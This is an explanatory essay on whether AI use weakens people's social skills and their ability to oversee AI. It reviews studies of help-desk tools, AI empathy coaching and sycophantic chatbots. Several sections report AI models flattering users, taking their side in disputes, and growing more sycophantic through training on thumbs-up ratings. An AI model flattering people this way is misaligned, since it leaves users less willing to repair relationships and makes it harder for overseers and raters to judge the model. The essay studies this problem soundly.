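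However, experience doesn't explain why some workers improved and others didn't. Workers who had followed the suggestions closely in their first month with the tool were much faster during outages, while those who had mostly ignored them were no faster than before, even after months with the tool. Both groups had spent that time doing the job. But workers chose how much to use the suggestions, so those who followed them closely may have been keener to learn.

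Roughly the opposite happened with fractions, where people who mainly asked the AI for answers did worse afterwards than those who asked for hints. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that a worker who ignores the AI's advice never sees how the customer would have reacted to it. A worker who tries an unfamiliar phrase sees the reaction almost immediately and can use the phrase again that afternoon, because half of all chats were about payroll, taxes or account access. Anna gets no such reaction to a condolence letter and may not write another for six months.

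### What happened to the best workers

The most skilled workers resolved no more problems per hour with the tool. They resolved a slightly smaller share of customers' problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied.

These workers had access to the AI during the decline, so it isn't evidence that they had lost any skill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that the AI's suggestions may have distracted them, or tempted them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one. The best workers increasingly followed the suggestions, at the same pace as everyone else, although they had little to gain.

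The most skilled workers also had the most skill to lose. The researchers broke down the outage results by how closely workers had followed the suggestions, but not by skill, so the average improvement could hide a decline among the best workers. Their experience is probably more relevant than a new recruit's to someone who already writes good condolence letters. That person might start sending acceptable letters instead, and after a few years might find good ones harder to write.

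### How far support chat resembles emotional work

Support workers have to manage other people's feelings, since customers swear at them and type in capitals. The tool's developers trained it to favour replies that express empathy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that after workers got the tool, their customers' messages became more positive by about half a standard deviation, and customers asked to speak to a manager almost a quarter less often. The tone of the workers' own messages barely changed, because they were already extremely polite. So customers may have been friendlier simply because their problems, such as payroll errors, had been fixed.

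But the average chat lasted 40 minutes, and workers spent much of that time diagnosing software problems. The researchers knew how long each chat took but not whether the worker had solved the problem, so the outage results are mainly about speed. A worker could get faster by learning where to find the right document, without becoming any better at calming an angry customer. A shorter chat helps a customer with a payroll problem, but Tom would not benefit from Anna offering her condolences faster.

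In *The Economics of Generative AI* (2024), Brynjolfsson and Li write that outages of the AI tool suggest it did not deskill the technical support workers. That is a fair conclusion about their speed over several months. The outages provide little evidence about empathy, because the researchers did not report how customers felt while the tool was down.

### AI-written messages to friends and family

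Email and messaging apps offered short suggested replies well before chatbots could draft a whole letter. Hohenstein and colleagues (2023) studied these suggestions, and *From Content to Strategy* (Wan and Hwang, 2026) cites their work as evidence that people can think worse of someone who uses AI in personal messages. Wan and Hwang also describe other research in which AI made messages sound more positive and the people who used it seemed to be making less effort. This early work dealt mainly with how messages came across rather than what the senders could later write by themselves.

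The risk of seeming insincere gives people a reason to keep writing their own messages. Wan and Hwang interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI for advice on communicating. Participants were happy to have AI write or polish messages to people such as bosses and tutors. With friends, partners and parents, they generally wanted ideas from AI but disliked its wording, which they found machine-like. One man said he could have come up with the words himself, but that AI gave him a perspective he hadn't considered.

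These people still practise expressing themselves, but they get less practice at working out what the other person thinks, which may be the more important skill. If Anna misreads Tom's wish to be left alone, she can write a beautiful message and still upset him.

### What users say they have learned or lost

About half of Wan and Hwang's participants said AI had really helped them manage their relationships, and they tended to use it less over time. Some said this was because they had learned its methods. One woman noticed that the AI always showed empathy before it gave advice. She now begins difficult conversations by acknowledging the other person's good intentions before giving her own view. A man who used to miss hints from the women he dated had asked AI what to do at each step with his girlfriend. He said he could now handle similar situations alone.

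If they are right, they learned a skill from AI and then no longer needed its help. But other participants used AI less because they were afraid of relying on it too much, so a drop in use doesn't prove learning. The man also has a girlfriend now, so he has less need for advice on finding one. The researchers advertised for people who ask AI about communication, so they may have missed those who tried it once and gave up.

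Some of what people learned may also be wrong. One blind participant was heartbroken when his parents refused to let him attend his grandfather's funeral, and he believed they saw him as a burden. AI suggested that they feared the grief would overwhelm him and worried about his safety in the crowd. He became more willing to talk to them, and the family grew closer. The AI's explanation is plausible, but it was a guess based on one side of the story, and it could have helped the family even if it was wrong. To find out whether he had become better at perspective-taking, researchers would need to ask his parents what they had been thinking and see how often he got it right.

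Another participant said that AI made her sound like a good communicator, and wondered whether she would still be one if she stopped using it.

The young Americans surveyed by Milton and colleagues gave a more negative account. Some used AI to help them console friends and family or to get advice on handling a relationship. One felt they had to talk to a chatbot to feel better whenever they had a strong emotion such as anxiety. Others described people they knew who couldn't respond to someone without asking AI first, or who couldn't process their emotions without it. Some participants gave favourable accounts, including one who said the AI's feedback had made them more sociable.

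The reports of fading social skills came mainly from these onlookers. An onlooker can see a friend consult a phone before answering, but can't tell whether the friend could have answered without it. The friend may have lost confidence but kept the ability. Several participants described something like this in themselves. One felt almost helpless without a chatbot, despite knowing that they could learn new things without one.

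The two studies also asked different questions. Wan and Hwang asked people to describe both when AI's suggestions had worked and when they hadn't, whereas Milton and colleagues asked about dependence. That probably helps explain why Wan and Hwang heard more about learning and Milton and colleagues heard more about decline. Both studies relied on what people said about themselves or their friends rather than testing anyone's skills.

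### Flattering advice and the willingness to apologise

AI systems tend to side with the user, although Wan and Hwang's participants often went to AI because they thought it was neutral. They said that friends take your side whatever you have done. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 AI models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done. On average, the models approved of the user's actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the forum had decided they were. The models took the poster's side in 51% of these cases.

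The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, and newer ones may flatter less. The human answers came mostly from strangers online, who have no friendship to protect, whereas a close friend might flatter Anna as much as any chatbot.

Cheng and colleagues then tested the effects of flattery in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined being the person at fault in a dispute taken from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, people chatted for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past with an AI that was set up either to support them or to disagree with them. Everyone then rated how right they felt they had been and how willing they were to repair things by apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing their behaviour. The table shows how the supported group differed from the criticised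 group on these seven-point scales.

| Experiment | People | Feeling of being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

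The effect on willingness to repair was much smaller for real conflicts, at about half a point. People who remember a quarrel themselves may be harder for an AI to sway. Cheng and colleagues also say in a 2025 preprint of the paper that they chose ambiguous, relatively low-stakes conflicts, partly to avoid distressing anyone. The results may not carry over to a divorce or a fight about an inheritance.

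The comparison may also overstate the harm of flattery. Nobody in these experiments received a neutral reply, because people often took the researchers' attempts at neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference between the groups could come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, and we can't tell how either group would have compared with people who got no advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues did compare a flattering AI with a neutral one, and found less harm of this kind. They found no loss of perspective-taking after one conversation, and no difference in intellectual humility (people's readiness to accept that they could be mistaken) after three weeks. But the flattering AI's advice was more self-centred and less considerate of others, so someone who followed it might treat people worse without becoming less humble.

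The harm also doesn't seem to depend on the advice coming from a machine. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, flattery had about the same effect whether people thought a human or an AI had written the reply. A sister who always agrees that Anna's brother is impossible may do her as much harm as a chatbot, but Anna can use the chatbot at any hour and as often as she likes.

### Unwilling or unable

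Cheng and colleagues also analysed letters participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Among people who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

This measures what people wrote, which is better than asking what they intended to do, but it isn't evidence that flattery made them worse at apologising. Someone who has been told he did nothing wrong has no reason to apologise. If he changed his mind the next day, he could presumably write as good an apology as before. To measure skill, the researchers could have asked everyone to write the best apology they could, then had people in the recipient's position rate how sincere it seemed.

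Unwillingness could turn into a loss of skill if it lasted. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Suppose Anna asks AI about every quarrel with her brother for two years, and it always agrees with her. She would probably apologise less often, so she would have fewer chances to see how he reacts to an apology. She would also have fewer reasons to imagine the quarrel from his side. Vallor makes the same argument about practice and feedback, and it is just as untested here.

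For that to happen, people would have to keep going back to an AI that flatters them, and many probably would. Cheng and colleagues' participants said they were 13% more likely to return to the flattering AI than to the critical one. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabeled flattering, neutral and challenging AIs, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

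Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions immediately after the advice, so we don't know how many later apologised. In the live chats, the researchers heard only the participant's side of the quarrel. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and a person who apologises too readily could benefit from hearing that she was right.

### Taking the AI away on purpose

None of these researchers had people send AI-written personal messages for months and then tested them without AI. The six-month trial outlined earlier, in which some people use AI for every difficult message and others write their own, would fill this gap. A third group could ask AI for advice but write the messages themselves, as many of Wan and Hwang's participants preferred to do.

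The tests should separate skill from willingness. Everyone could apologise for something that was clearly their fault, such as forgetting to collect a friend's child from school. They could also read messages from real people and guess what the senders meant, and their guesses could be checked against the senders' own explanations. A phone call with an actor playing an upset friend would show whether people who were out of practice at writing were still good at talking.

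The trial would probably have to be large. Tatel and Ackerman's estimate for physical skills suggests a loss of about half a standard deviation after six months without use, and people who delegate only their difficult messages would probably lose much less. The table shows roughly how many people the trial would need, half using AI and half not, to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of a given size.

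| Loss of skill (standard deviations) | People needed in total |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 130 |
| 0.3 | 350 |
| 0.2 | 790 |
| 0.1 | 3,140 |

These figures assume that nobody drops out or cheats, which is unlikely over six months.

Most people also write too few difficult messages for a trial like this. It would be easier to study people who write them every week, such as hospital staff who answer complaints from bereaved families. A hospital could give AI drafting to some teams several months before others, choosing the order at random. The help-desk researchers had to wait for a crash to see what workers could do alone, but a hospital could switch the AI off for one day a month. It could then ask the families who received that day's letters how they felt about them.

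## Can practice with AI make people better at supporting others?

People can also use AI to practise supporting someone, as Anna could by rehearsing her phone call to Tom. In two randomised experiments, people who got feedback from AI gave better support in unaided chats soon afterwards. Practice without feedback did little good, and in one of the experiments people's replies became less empathetic afterwards. The evidence that such gains carry over to real people comes from small studies of autistic people, and it is unclear how long the gains last.

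### A coach between conversations

In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 American adults to comfort an AI that played someone in trouble. Each person had three text conversations of about four minutes, each with a different character, such as a woman who had just lost her job or a man whose father had died the week before.

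The researchers randomly divided people into four groups, which differed in what happened after the first and second conversations. One group got no feedback. Another watched videos, each under a minute long, in which an expert explained how to comfort a friend. A third read about 120 words of comments from an AI coach on what they had just written, and could ask it questions. The fourth got both the videos and the coach.

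An AI judge then scored every conversation on six behaviours. People gained points for encouraging the other person to say more, acknowledging their feelings and showing that they had understood. They lost points for giving advice nobody had asked for, turning the conversation to themselves and brushing feelings aside. Total scores could range from −12 to 12.

| Group | Reliably improved | Reliably got worse | Average effect on score (standard deviations) |
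|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 2.9% | 1.6% | – |
| Videos | 9.0% | 1.6% | 0.55 |
| AI coach | 21.6% | 0.4% | 0.98 |
| Videos and AI coach | 26.3% | 0.4% | 1.26 |

"Reliably" means a person's score changed by more than random variation between conversations would explain. A four-minute chat is a rough test, so many people who improved a little would not count as reliably improved. The coach could therefore have a large average effect even though only about a fifth of its users reliably improved.

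The coach did more than the videos to get people to ask questions, acknowledge feelings and show understanding. But the videos reduced unwanted advice as much as the coach did. Perhaps people can follow a rule like "don't give advice" as soon as they hear it, but need feedback to notice when they missed a chance to ask more.

The paper includes the first and third conversations of one of the participants who improved most. In the first, a woman has just learned that her mother has cancer. The participant replies that his or her own mother had it last year, and later says "take a leave of absence first". In the third, after two rounds of coaching, the participant asks a son whose father has died "what is your fondest memory of him?", and he describes their summer fishing trips. The participant hadn't learned everything, though, and ends by telling him that his father "wouldnt want you to feel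 sad".

### How far to trust the scores

People had their second and third conversations without the coach's help, so the scores measure unaided performance, but only minutes after the coaching, in text, and with an AI partner.

GPT-4o played the person in trouble, coached the participants and judged them. It used the same six rules to coach and to judge, so it marked participants on what it had just taught them. The characters' backstories also fit those rules. In one, friends tell a bereaved son "Time heals all wounds" when he needs someone to acknowledge his pain. But a real person who has lost a job may want the name of someone who is hiring as much as sympathy.

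Human raters agreed with the AI judge when the difference in scores was large. Kumar and colleagues showed 150 people pairs of conversations and asked which would make someone feel more heard. Raters chose the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time when the scores differed by one point (about chance), 73% when they differed by five points, and 93% when they differed by ten.

The AI coach raised scores by about 2.9 points on average. Kumar and colleagues say an observer would therefore prefer the coached conversation about two thirds of the time, but the statistical model they fitted to the raters' choices implies about 58%. The raters also didn't compare the same person's conversations before and after coaching. So an observer would probably notice the average improvement only some of the time, and nobody knows whether a person in real distress would notice it.

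People seldom just repeated the coach's phrases. In the coach-only group, they used one of its recommended sentences in only 1.3% of conversations, although they reused a short fragment such as "it sounds like" in about a quarter. Their replies also remained much more varied than those AI models wrote for the same task.

### Feeling empathy without showing it

Before the conversations, participants answered questions about how empathetic they were. Those who described themselves as more empathetic did not comfort the AI characters any better. Their answers explained less than half a percent of the differences in scores.

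Most of the questions were about feeling other people's emotions, such as whether someone feels pain in their own leg when a film character's leg is injured. A person could often react this way and still care little about a colleague's bad day, or care a lot and rarely react this way. So the result suggests that people need more than strong feelings to comfort others well, not that caring is irrelevant.

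People also misjudged how well they had done. After their conversations, 87% said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", while the AI judge rated 9% as having done so effectively. A strict judge could explain much of that gap, but not why people who rated themselves higher on showing understanding scored no better than those who rated themselves lower.

This result is hopeful in one respect, because if many people care but don't know what to say, they may need only a little instruction. For example, Anna may feel deeply for Tom but still write mostly about her own mother's death, and a coach could point that out in a sentence.

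### Practice without feedback

In Kumar's experiment, people who practised without feedback hardly changed. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, found a worse result for practice alone. They recruited 94 novice counsellors online, none with more than a year's counselling experience. Most had studied or were studying subjects such as psychology or social work.

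Everyone spent ten minutes chatting with a simulated client, twenty minutes practising with a second one, and ten minutes with a third. During the practice, a randomly chosen half could read AI feedback on each message after sending it. The feedback pointed out strengths and weaknesses, explained them and offered an alternative reply. For each kind of message, the table shows how many percentage points its share rose or fell between the first chat and the last.

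| Kind of message | Practice alone | Practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 |
| Good reflection of what the client said | +1.4 | +3.7 |
| Good question | +2.4 | +6.6 |
| Poor suggestion | −5.9 | −5.5 |

Empathy rose in the group that received feedback, possibly by chance, and fell in the group that received none, which probably wasn't chance. The difference between the groups was large, at 0.72 standard deviations.

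Louie and colleagues think the simulated clients caused part of the fall. They had told the AI to resist suggestions, and counsellors in both groups learned to make fewer bad ones. But the clients responded in much the same way to warm and cold replies, so counsellors who practised alone had no reason to stay warm. This resembles Shevlin's worry that undemanding chatbots are a poor training environment, although these clients were quite demanding about advice.

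The last client was also less open about feelings than the first, which gave everyone fewer chances to show empathy. No group skipped the practice, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall came from practising and how much from the change of client. But both groups met the same clients, so the advantage of feedback is more certain.

The counsellors who practised alone became more confident in skills such as listening and reflecting feelings, but their replies became less empathetic. Like them, experienced therapists tend to overestimate themselves and seldom learn which of their remarks went wrong. Someone who rehearses difficult conversations with an ordinary chatbot and never asks for criticism could also become overconfident without learning what they did wrong.

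The same probably applies to learning to handle conflict. *Rehearsal* (2023) describes a system that lets an employee, for example, practise a dispute with a simulated customer. The paper argues that learning this skill requires repeated practice with immediate feedback, and that an off-the-shelf AI model may produce messages that distract from learning.

### From the chatbot to a human conversation

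Unlike the previous two experiments, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults* (Koegel, Ponder and colleagues) tested people with a human partner. The study included 30 autistic people aged 11 to 35 who could hold a conversation but had trouble responding with empathy. Many autistic people are comfortable with how they communicate, but nearly everyone who volunteered for the study said they wanted to improve.

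Half of the participants used a chatbot called Noora, which was built on GPT-4, while the others waited their turn. Noora presented a statement such as "My current job is too stressful". The user said whether it was positive, neutral or negative, then typed or spoke a reply. Noora graded the reply, explained the grade and, if the reply lacked empathy, showed a better one. The Noora group was asked to do this ten times a day, five days a week, for four weeks.

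Before and after those weeks, a specialist talked with each participant by video for about 20 minutes and slipped in at least five remarks that called for empathy, such as a mention of waking up with a bad headache. The Noora group's share of empathetic replies rose from 16.7% to 50.9%, while the waiting group's went from 28.9% to 31.4%. In nearly all the later conversations, the specialist didn't know which group the participant was in.

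One participant answered a remark about a twisted ankle with "Um, um, um, I don't know what to say." Four weeks later, after hearing that the specialist's friend had broken her shoulder, the participant said sorry and asked whether the friend needed surgery.

The trial is small, and its randomisation partly broke down. Noora malfunctioned at first, so the researchers replaced the first ten people assigned to it with ten new recruits, which meant that most of the Noora group was not randomly assigned. The group also started with lower scores, and people who do unusually badly on one test tend to do better on the next anyway. These problems probably make the benefit look somewhat larger than it was, but they seem unlikely to explain a rise of 34 points.

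The test was also fairly easy, since "Oh no!" and "Bummer" both counted as empathetic replies to bad news. Either is a real improvement for someone who used to say nothing, but consoling a friend through a divorce takes much more skill.

Noora's users correctly judged whether a statement was positive, neutral or negative about 93% of the time, so most of them could already tell when someone had bad news. They struggled to find something to say. Kumar's participants seem to have had a milder form of the same problem.

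*Stanford scientists’ AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show* (Dolan, 2026) also describes a second study, in which three autistic interns at a hospital used Noora three days a week. Job coaches started short conversations with them without warning and mentioned, for instance, a mistake or feeling overwhelmed. One intern responded with empathy about half the time before using Noora and 75% to 100% of the time afterwards. The other two also improved. Each intern started using Noora at a different time and improved soon after, which makes coincidence less likely. The sample was very small, but an unexpected remark at work is closer to ordinary life than a scheduled video call.

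Such tests matter because people can get better at an exercise without getting better at anything else. In Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* (2025), Koegel says that much of the AI research shows autistic students improving within a program but not in real life. *Designing Social Robots for Social-Cognition Training with Autistic Adults* (2026) cites an analysis of 52 studies in which the realism of the training was among the best predictors of whether its benefits carried over. That finding favours role-play with a lifelike partner over practice with isolated statements, provided the learner also gets feedback.

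### Company without coaching

Simply having an AI companion may not teach children to deal with people. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied 40 autistic children aged five to nine in China who already had a small talking robot at home. The robot told stories, set quizzes and chatted, and some of its games involved naming feelings, but it had no set programme for teaching social skills. The researchers randomly chose half the families to put the robot away for eight weeks.

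Children who kept the robot became less anxious. But children whose robot was put away improved more in their interest in other people, their empathy and their ability to read emotions from pictures of eyes. Parents rated interest and empathy, and they knew whether the robot had been put away. The children took the picture test themselves, so parents' expectations are less likely to have affected those scores.

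Of the 18 families without the robot who stayed in the study, 11 said they had spent more time on shared activities such as reading or playing outside. The children may have benefited from that time with their parents, which would fit the idea that AI companions can displace useful practice. Noora's users were older and used it only briefly each day, so it probably displaced very little.

### How long the gains last

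Louie and colleagues tested their counsellors within a single 75-minute session. Koegel and colleagues tested people at the end of the four weeks and report no later test. They offered a few of those who had improved little another four weeks with Noora, and all of them made further progress, but this doesn't show whether gains last after practice stops.

Counsellors who took workshops in motivational interviewing lost some of the skill they had gained within months unless they got further coaching. People who spend twenty minutes with an AI coach could easily lose more of what they learn, but the AI could provide refresher sessions much more cheaply than a human trainer.

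### When coaching turns into delegation

In all the successful training, people had to respond in their own words before the AI commented. Kumar's coach gave its comments between conversations, so nobody could paste them into the conversation they referred to. Noora showed its sample answer only after the user had tried. Louie and colleagues gave feedback after each message because other studies had found that suggestions offered while people are writing can distract them and make them dependent on help. The customer-support workers did learn from suggestions they saw before replying, but they could watch how customers reacted.

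Coaching leaves people to work out what to say and gives them specific feedback on how well they did, whereas delegation removes that effort. The same chatbot can do either. Suppose Anna asks what is wrong with her letter to Tom. If the chatbot tells her that the second paragraph is about her own loss and she rewrites it, she has practised imagining how Tom would read it. If it sends back a finished letter and she signs it, she has delegated the work, even though she only asked for criticism.

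Good coaching can also be unpleasant. One counsellor in Louie's study got suggestions on six of seven messages and said, "It feels like nothing's ever going to be right for this AI." The counsellor also worried about turning into an "off the shelf counselor". Companies could make their coaches gentler, and people tend to prefer AI that agrees with them, but a coach that praised every letter might teach Anna no more than practising alone.

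## Would weaker social judgment make people worse at overseeing AI?

People who lost much of their social judgment would probably be easier for AI to flatter or mislead. But people were never very good at detecting deception, and nobody has shown that using AI makes them worse at it. The danger is most plausible for professionals who supervise AI systems that counsel or serve others, because they may stop doing the work that taught them what to look for. Testing and monitoring can so far do only part of these professionals' job.

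### The worry as a chain

Oversight means checking what AI systems do and produce, with the power to correct, refuse or stop them. The worry that AI use could undermine it depends on four claims:

1. People judge AI partly with the skills they use on each other, such as noticing flattery, pressure, evasion and false warmth.
2. Using AI for social and emotional work weakens those skills.
3. People don't notice the loss.
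4. Nothing else does the job in their place.

*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that chatbots weaken users' judgment by giving a single confident answer in the style of a helpful conversation. It describes the resulting deskilling as "not abrupt or immediately visible". However, it is a position paper that relies on other people's studies, and this argument is more about weighing evidence than dealing with people.

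How much a loss would matter depends on who is doing the judging.

| Who judges | What they need to notice | If they miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A user, such as Anna asking about a quarrel | That the chatbot is taking her side too readily | She treats her brother unfairly |
| A professional who supervises an AI counsellor | That the AI is soothing a client who needs urgent help | The client comes to harm |
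| A rater who compares replies to train a model | That the more pleasant reply is the worse one | The model learns to flatter everyone |

### Do people judge AI as they judge each other?

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) found a link between perspective-taking and how well people work with AI. They analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two AI models. They then used other AI models to score people's messages for how much the writer considered what information the AI had. A message like "you can't see the diagram, so I'll describe it" would presumably have scored well.

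People with higher scores did better with AI but had no clear advantage working alone. A given person also tended to get better replies on questions where they had shown more perspective-taking. This makes it less likely that the scores only reflected experience with AI, since a person's experience doesn't change much from one question to the next.

However, a clear message may get a good reply whether or not its writer thought about the AI's point of view. Riedl and Weidmann accept that they can't show cause and effect. They also didn't test how well participants understood other people, so we don't know whether Anna would get worse at working with AI if she got worse at understanding her sister. And getting good help with a physics problem is a different skill from noticing flattery.

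Research on lying suggests that people may not have much skill to lose. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, combined results from 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths without special training or equipment. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, which fits the paper's finding that people tend to assume those they deal with are honest.

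Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a later analysis by the same researchers, which found that people differed little in their ability to detect lies and that experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones. If experience doesn't make people better at detecting lies, a little less of it probably won't make them much worse.

This evidence has limits too. Participants had to decide on the spot, whereas Anna may realise that her brother is lying because she knows where he was on Saturday. Flattery also differs from lying, because a flattering chatbot may say nothing false. It might tell Anna that her feelings are understandable, which is true, and leave out that her brother's are too. To notice this, she has to think about what is missing, which the studies of lies didn't test.

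Ordinary social cues can also mislead people when the speaker is a machine. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), another meta-analysis, found a strong correlation between how incompetent people seem and whether others judge them to be lying (r = .59). Chatbots write fluently even when they are wrong, so anyone who relies on this cue will tend to trust them too much.

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022) tested whether people could tell if a human or an AI had written short self-descriptions. Participants took first-person speech and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, although neither was reliable. They also thought grammatical mistakes pointed to AI, but descriptions with mistakes were less likely to be AI-generated. The researchers then used these judgments to select AI-written descriptions that would seem human, and readers rated them as more human than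 descriptions written by people.

So people probably apply some of their social habits to AI, but those habits don't protect them much. A person who responds strongly to warmth may be a better friend than one who doesn't, but also easier for a chatbot to win over.

### Supervisors who no longer do the work

The earlier evidence gives little reason to expect that ordinary use of AI will make adults much worse at dealing with people. Professionals who switch from doing a job to supervising a machine that does it lose far more practice than ordinary users do. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) used examples from industrial plants and aircraft to explain why that loss could be dangerous.

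Designers automate a plant partly because they consider human operators unreliable, but they still ask those operators to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argues that automation removes the practice operators need to do this. Skills such as adjusting the controls smoothly get worse without use, so a formerly experienced operator "may now be an inexperienced one". Operators also learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and classroom lessons are a poor substitute. When they have to take over, something has usually gone wrong already, so they need more skill than on a normal day.

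Watching the system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites research in which even highly motivated people could not stay attentive for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic controls can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control.

Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand and were still "riding on their skills". Their successors would never have acquired those skills, which is a different problem from atrophy.

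Suppose a counselling service lets an AI talk to new clients while Maria, a counsellor for twenty years, reads the transcripts. When a client writes "I'm fine now, sorry to bother you", Maria suspects that he isn't, because several of her own clients said the same thing and later told her how bad they had felt. A successor who has only ever read transcripts may believe him. Maria could also miss the warning sign if the previous 199 transcripts contained nothing worrying and she has started to skim.

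Maria's position is better than a plant operator's in some ways. She talks to people all day, so she keeps up many of her social skills, and she usually has more time to think about a transcript than an operator has to think about an alarm. But ordinary conversation gives her little practice with people in crisis. It is unclear how much her successor would lose by not seeing clients, since therapists don't seem to improve much with experience unless they get good feedback.

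Bainbridge's paper is mainly an argument, supported by studies of industrial work, and it doesn't show how large the loss would be. Later evidence is mixed. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies from three fields and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. The researchers looked for cases where the problem persisted, so their review doesn't show how common it is. Airline pilots kept their hand-flying skills better than their ability to do the thinking that automation usually does for them, and findings from colonoscopy studies conflict on whether doctors get worse at all.

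Bainbridge also suggests that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Similarly, Maria's successor could talk to every tenth client herself and rehearse rare emergencies with simulated clients, provided someone gives her feedback. Bainbridge points out that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. Training could therefore reduce the money a service saves by using an AI counsellor.

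### What people can learn from exposure

Using AI a lot can also improve people's judgment of it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked people to read articles and say whether a human or an AI had written them. Five of the readers often used AI for writing or editing, and their majority verdict was wrong for only one of 300 articles.

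The first 60 articles were also given to four people who didn't use AI for writing.

| | Frequent users (5) | Others (4) |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles they recognised | 93% | 57% |
| Human articles they wrongly attributed to AI | 4% | 52% |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 4.4 | 4.0 |

The researchers didn't train the participants or tell them which answers were wrong. The frequent users had apparently learned which words AI models overuse and how the models tend to structure an article. The others suspected any unusual word or neutral tone, and they were almost as confident as the frequent users even though their accuracy was close to chance.

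Exposure may not fully explain the readers' skill. Russell and colleagues found one excellent reader among the first five they tested, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. All four did well, so luck is unlikely to explain the result. But people who edit and write for a living may have been unusually careful readers before they used AI.

Their skill could also go out of date. One of the five readers recognised at least 87% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17% of those by a newer model, o1-pro, and none of the o1-pro articles that had been adjusted to sound more human. The other four still did well, but all of these models date from 2024, and current ones may be harder to recognise.

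Recognising AI text doesn't protect Anna from flattery, because she already knows she is talking to a chatbot. But a frequent user might come to recognise flattery as one of a chatbot's habits. Someone whose last forty questions were each called "really thoughtful" may stop taking it as a compliment. Nobody seems to have tested whether heavy users learn to discount flattery, and the many people who prefer it have little reason to.

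### Would people notice?

People often fail to notice when a chatbot agrees with them too much. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to fix two faulty programs, each with a different chatbot. One chatbot supported the students' mistaken beliefs about the problem and the other corrected them. The students did worse and followed bad advice more often with the agreeable chatbot. Yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 17 of the 24 noticed no difference.

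With so few students, the true share who would miss the difference could be anywhere from about half to 85%. The researchers also made the difference hard to spot by designing the chatbots to behave alike except when a student was wrong about something. A student who doesn't know the right answer can't easily tell agreement from good advice. So these students mainly lacked knowledge of machine learning, and better social skills might not have helped them much.

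Anna knows far more about her brother than those students knew about machine learning, but people can miss flattery in personal matters too. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattering advice, participants described the flattering AI as objective or unbiased about as often as the critical one, in 7% and 8% of their written comments. This is weak evidence, since most people didn't mention objectivity at all.

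Some users do notice when an AI is sycophantic. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions and found serious concern about ChatGPT's sycophancy in about 9% of them. Some people worried that constant approval could encourage users to cut off friends or family. Others liked being validated and compared it to an accepted technique in psychotherapy. The study doesn't measure how many users fail to notice sycophancy, because people who post about it have already noticed it.

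None of these researchers tested whether people get worse at noticing flattery as they use AI more. The studies suggest that many people miss it from the start, which is a problem for oversight even if nobody loses any skill.

People can also oversee AI badly even when they have the skill to do it well. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed an older data set of 1,621 people, some of whom saw an AI's advice with an explanation but couldn't discuss it. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse on average than people who worked alone. Those who worked alone often answered these questions correctly, so the problem was that people deferred to the AI. Likewise, Maria might recognise a worrying message on her own but overlook it if the AI had already marked the client as low risk.

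### When raters prefer flattery

Mistakes by raters can spread further than mistakes by users or supervisors. Developers ask raters to compare a model's replies, then train the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. Companies can also train models on ordinary users' reactions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. According to Bo and colleagues, the company blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

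Asking more raters doesn't solve this problem. In the study by Russell and colleagues, the five readers made different mistakes, so a majority vote cancelled most of them out. But a liking for flattery is a mistake that many raters share, and a majority vote can amplify it. For example, if 55% of raters prefer the flattering reply and they vote independently, a panel of five would choose it by majority about 59% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 84%.

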